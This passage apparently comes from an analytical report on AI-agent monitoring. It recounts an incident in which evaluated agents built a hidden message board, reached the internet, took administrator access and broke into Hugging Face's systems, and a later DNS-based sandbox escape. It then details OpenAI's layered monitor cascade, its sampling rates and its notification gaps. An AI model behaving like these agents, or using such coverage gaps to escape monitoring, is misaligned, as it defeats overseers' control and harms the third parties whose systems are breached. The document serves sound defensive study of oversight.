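Records from the scaffold could provide such a test. They show whether an agent opened the answer file, changed the tests or searched for the solution online, so a developer can use them to label the activations from the same moments. The developer can then check whether the probe responds to honest attempts at impossible tasks. Once the probe is in use, an investigator can use high scores to choose which part of a long session to read first, then read the tool requests to see what the agent did there.

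### The unsanctioned message board

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a working monitor examines. Even an accurate monitor is useless for activity it never receives, and the Hugging Face incident shows that a gap in coverage can last for weeks. The main account is OpenAI's own, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the 27 June alert from the technical report.

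| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the package server, asking others for a missing file | No reported response |
| Late May | They reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the server | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
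| 4–5 July | Their heavy use caused an outage | The security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the server, which also erased the board |
| 8 July | They built a new board out of directory names | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's systems | No reported response |
| 19 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | An alert about unusual use of credentials led to the investigation |

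OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these training environments, so a log of the scaffold's message tool would have been accurate but empty. The agents sent their messages through ordinary requests to a server they had permission to use. A monitor could find the messages only by reading the content of those requests or the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI already used monitors to read chains of thought in many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in the evaluations in this incident. When OpenAI later ran the monitors on the recorded transcripts, they were very effective at flagging the activity.

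It would be better for the operator to list every place where one agent can write something that another can read, such as package servers, shared disks, caches and public web pages. A list of official message channels would not have revealed the gap. The operator can then close each place or record what passes through it. OpenAI found that exchanges between agents often began when one agent left a file for its own later use and another came across it, so a shared place can become a channel even if no agent set out to create one.

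The readings also have to reach someone who understands them and has the authority to act. Staff saw parts of the activity in late May and again in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. The combined effect of such losses can be large. If monitors cover 90% of an operator's sessions, catch 90% of the serious cases there, and responders act correctly on 80% of the alerts, the operator stops

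0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65%

of serious cases. For these evaluations, the first factor was zero as far as the chain-of-thought monitors were concerned, so improving their accuracy would not have helped.

After the incident, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use.

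### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the expanded monitoring system, a cascade of four layers, numbered from zero, with people at the end.

| Layer | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's activations | Flag possible problems, with many false alarms |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of evaluations |
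| 2. Investigative agent | The agent's longer history, including earlier context windows | Reconstructs what happened, if necessary by running code |
| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Compares them with the transcript and decides whether to alert a person |

Layer 0 sends the reviewer everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The random sample lets OpenAI measure how much misbehaviour the probes miss. If the reviewer found no misbehaviour in 10,000 sampled cases, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the rate in unflagged traffic was below about 3 in 10,000, provided that the reviewer reliably recognises misbehaviour.

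The sample is much less useful for catching cases that the probes miss, because each one has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If cases are sampled independently, an agent would have to produce 14 of them before the reviewer had a better than 50% chance of seeing at least one.

OpenAI sends all traffic from reinforcement-learning runs for its most advanced models and from its internal use of Codex straight to the reviewer, without screening it with probes first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes raise too many false alarms on this traffic or that they miss too much. Either way, OpenAI evidently doesn't yet want to rely on probes to decide what the reviewer reads there.

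For the same two kinds of traffic, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. The second check catches text that is about to leave the agent's context. A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it judge whether an instruction permitted the action.

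Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves further study even if it poses no immediate danger. Layer 3 applies only to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex. It adds evidence beyond the agent's own words, so the investigator can notice, for example, when a transcript describes a routine download but the network log shows a connection to an unknown address. For work outside Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

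High-priority alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones can pause the affected work automatically. But according to Diario TI, there are too many false alarms to keep notifications on around the clock for all activity. Only alerts about the training of the most advanced models can wake someone at night. Notifications for other traffic go out only during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are off. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

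The monitors run asynchronously, so the agent continues working while they read. When they flag an example during training, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged so that the model has no incentive to hide its reasoning. This protects the chain of thought as an observation point, but the misconduct may still earn its reward, and training may reinforce it until someone fixes the task that allowed it. Asynchronous monitors also detect most actions only after they have happened, so sandboxes and permissions still have to prevent those that would do immediate harm.

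OpenAI tested the system by replaying the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them.

The replay is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about future incidents. OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the replay tested them on a case they suited. The 30 hours also seem to be counted from an escape in July, although agents had first reached the internet in May. An alert helps only if somebody responds. The agents were taking part in an evaluation and the break-in began on Saturday, 11 July, so under the present notification rules, a response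 could have depended on whether the alert arrived before working hours ended on Friday. No independent check of the replay has appeared.

A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an isolated environment through DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the containment. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, and OpenAI has not published any. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more in its tests than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

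Outside reviewers found gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They estimated that it could examine only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

A modified version of the system monitors some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. This version doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product supports it, it can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It covers requests with tools through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through the older Chat Completions interface, and agreements not to store a customer's data can limit how much context it receives. Customers it doesn't cover have to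 monitor their agents at points in their own scaffold and operating system.
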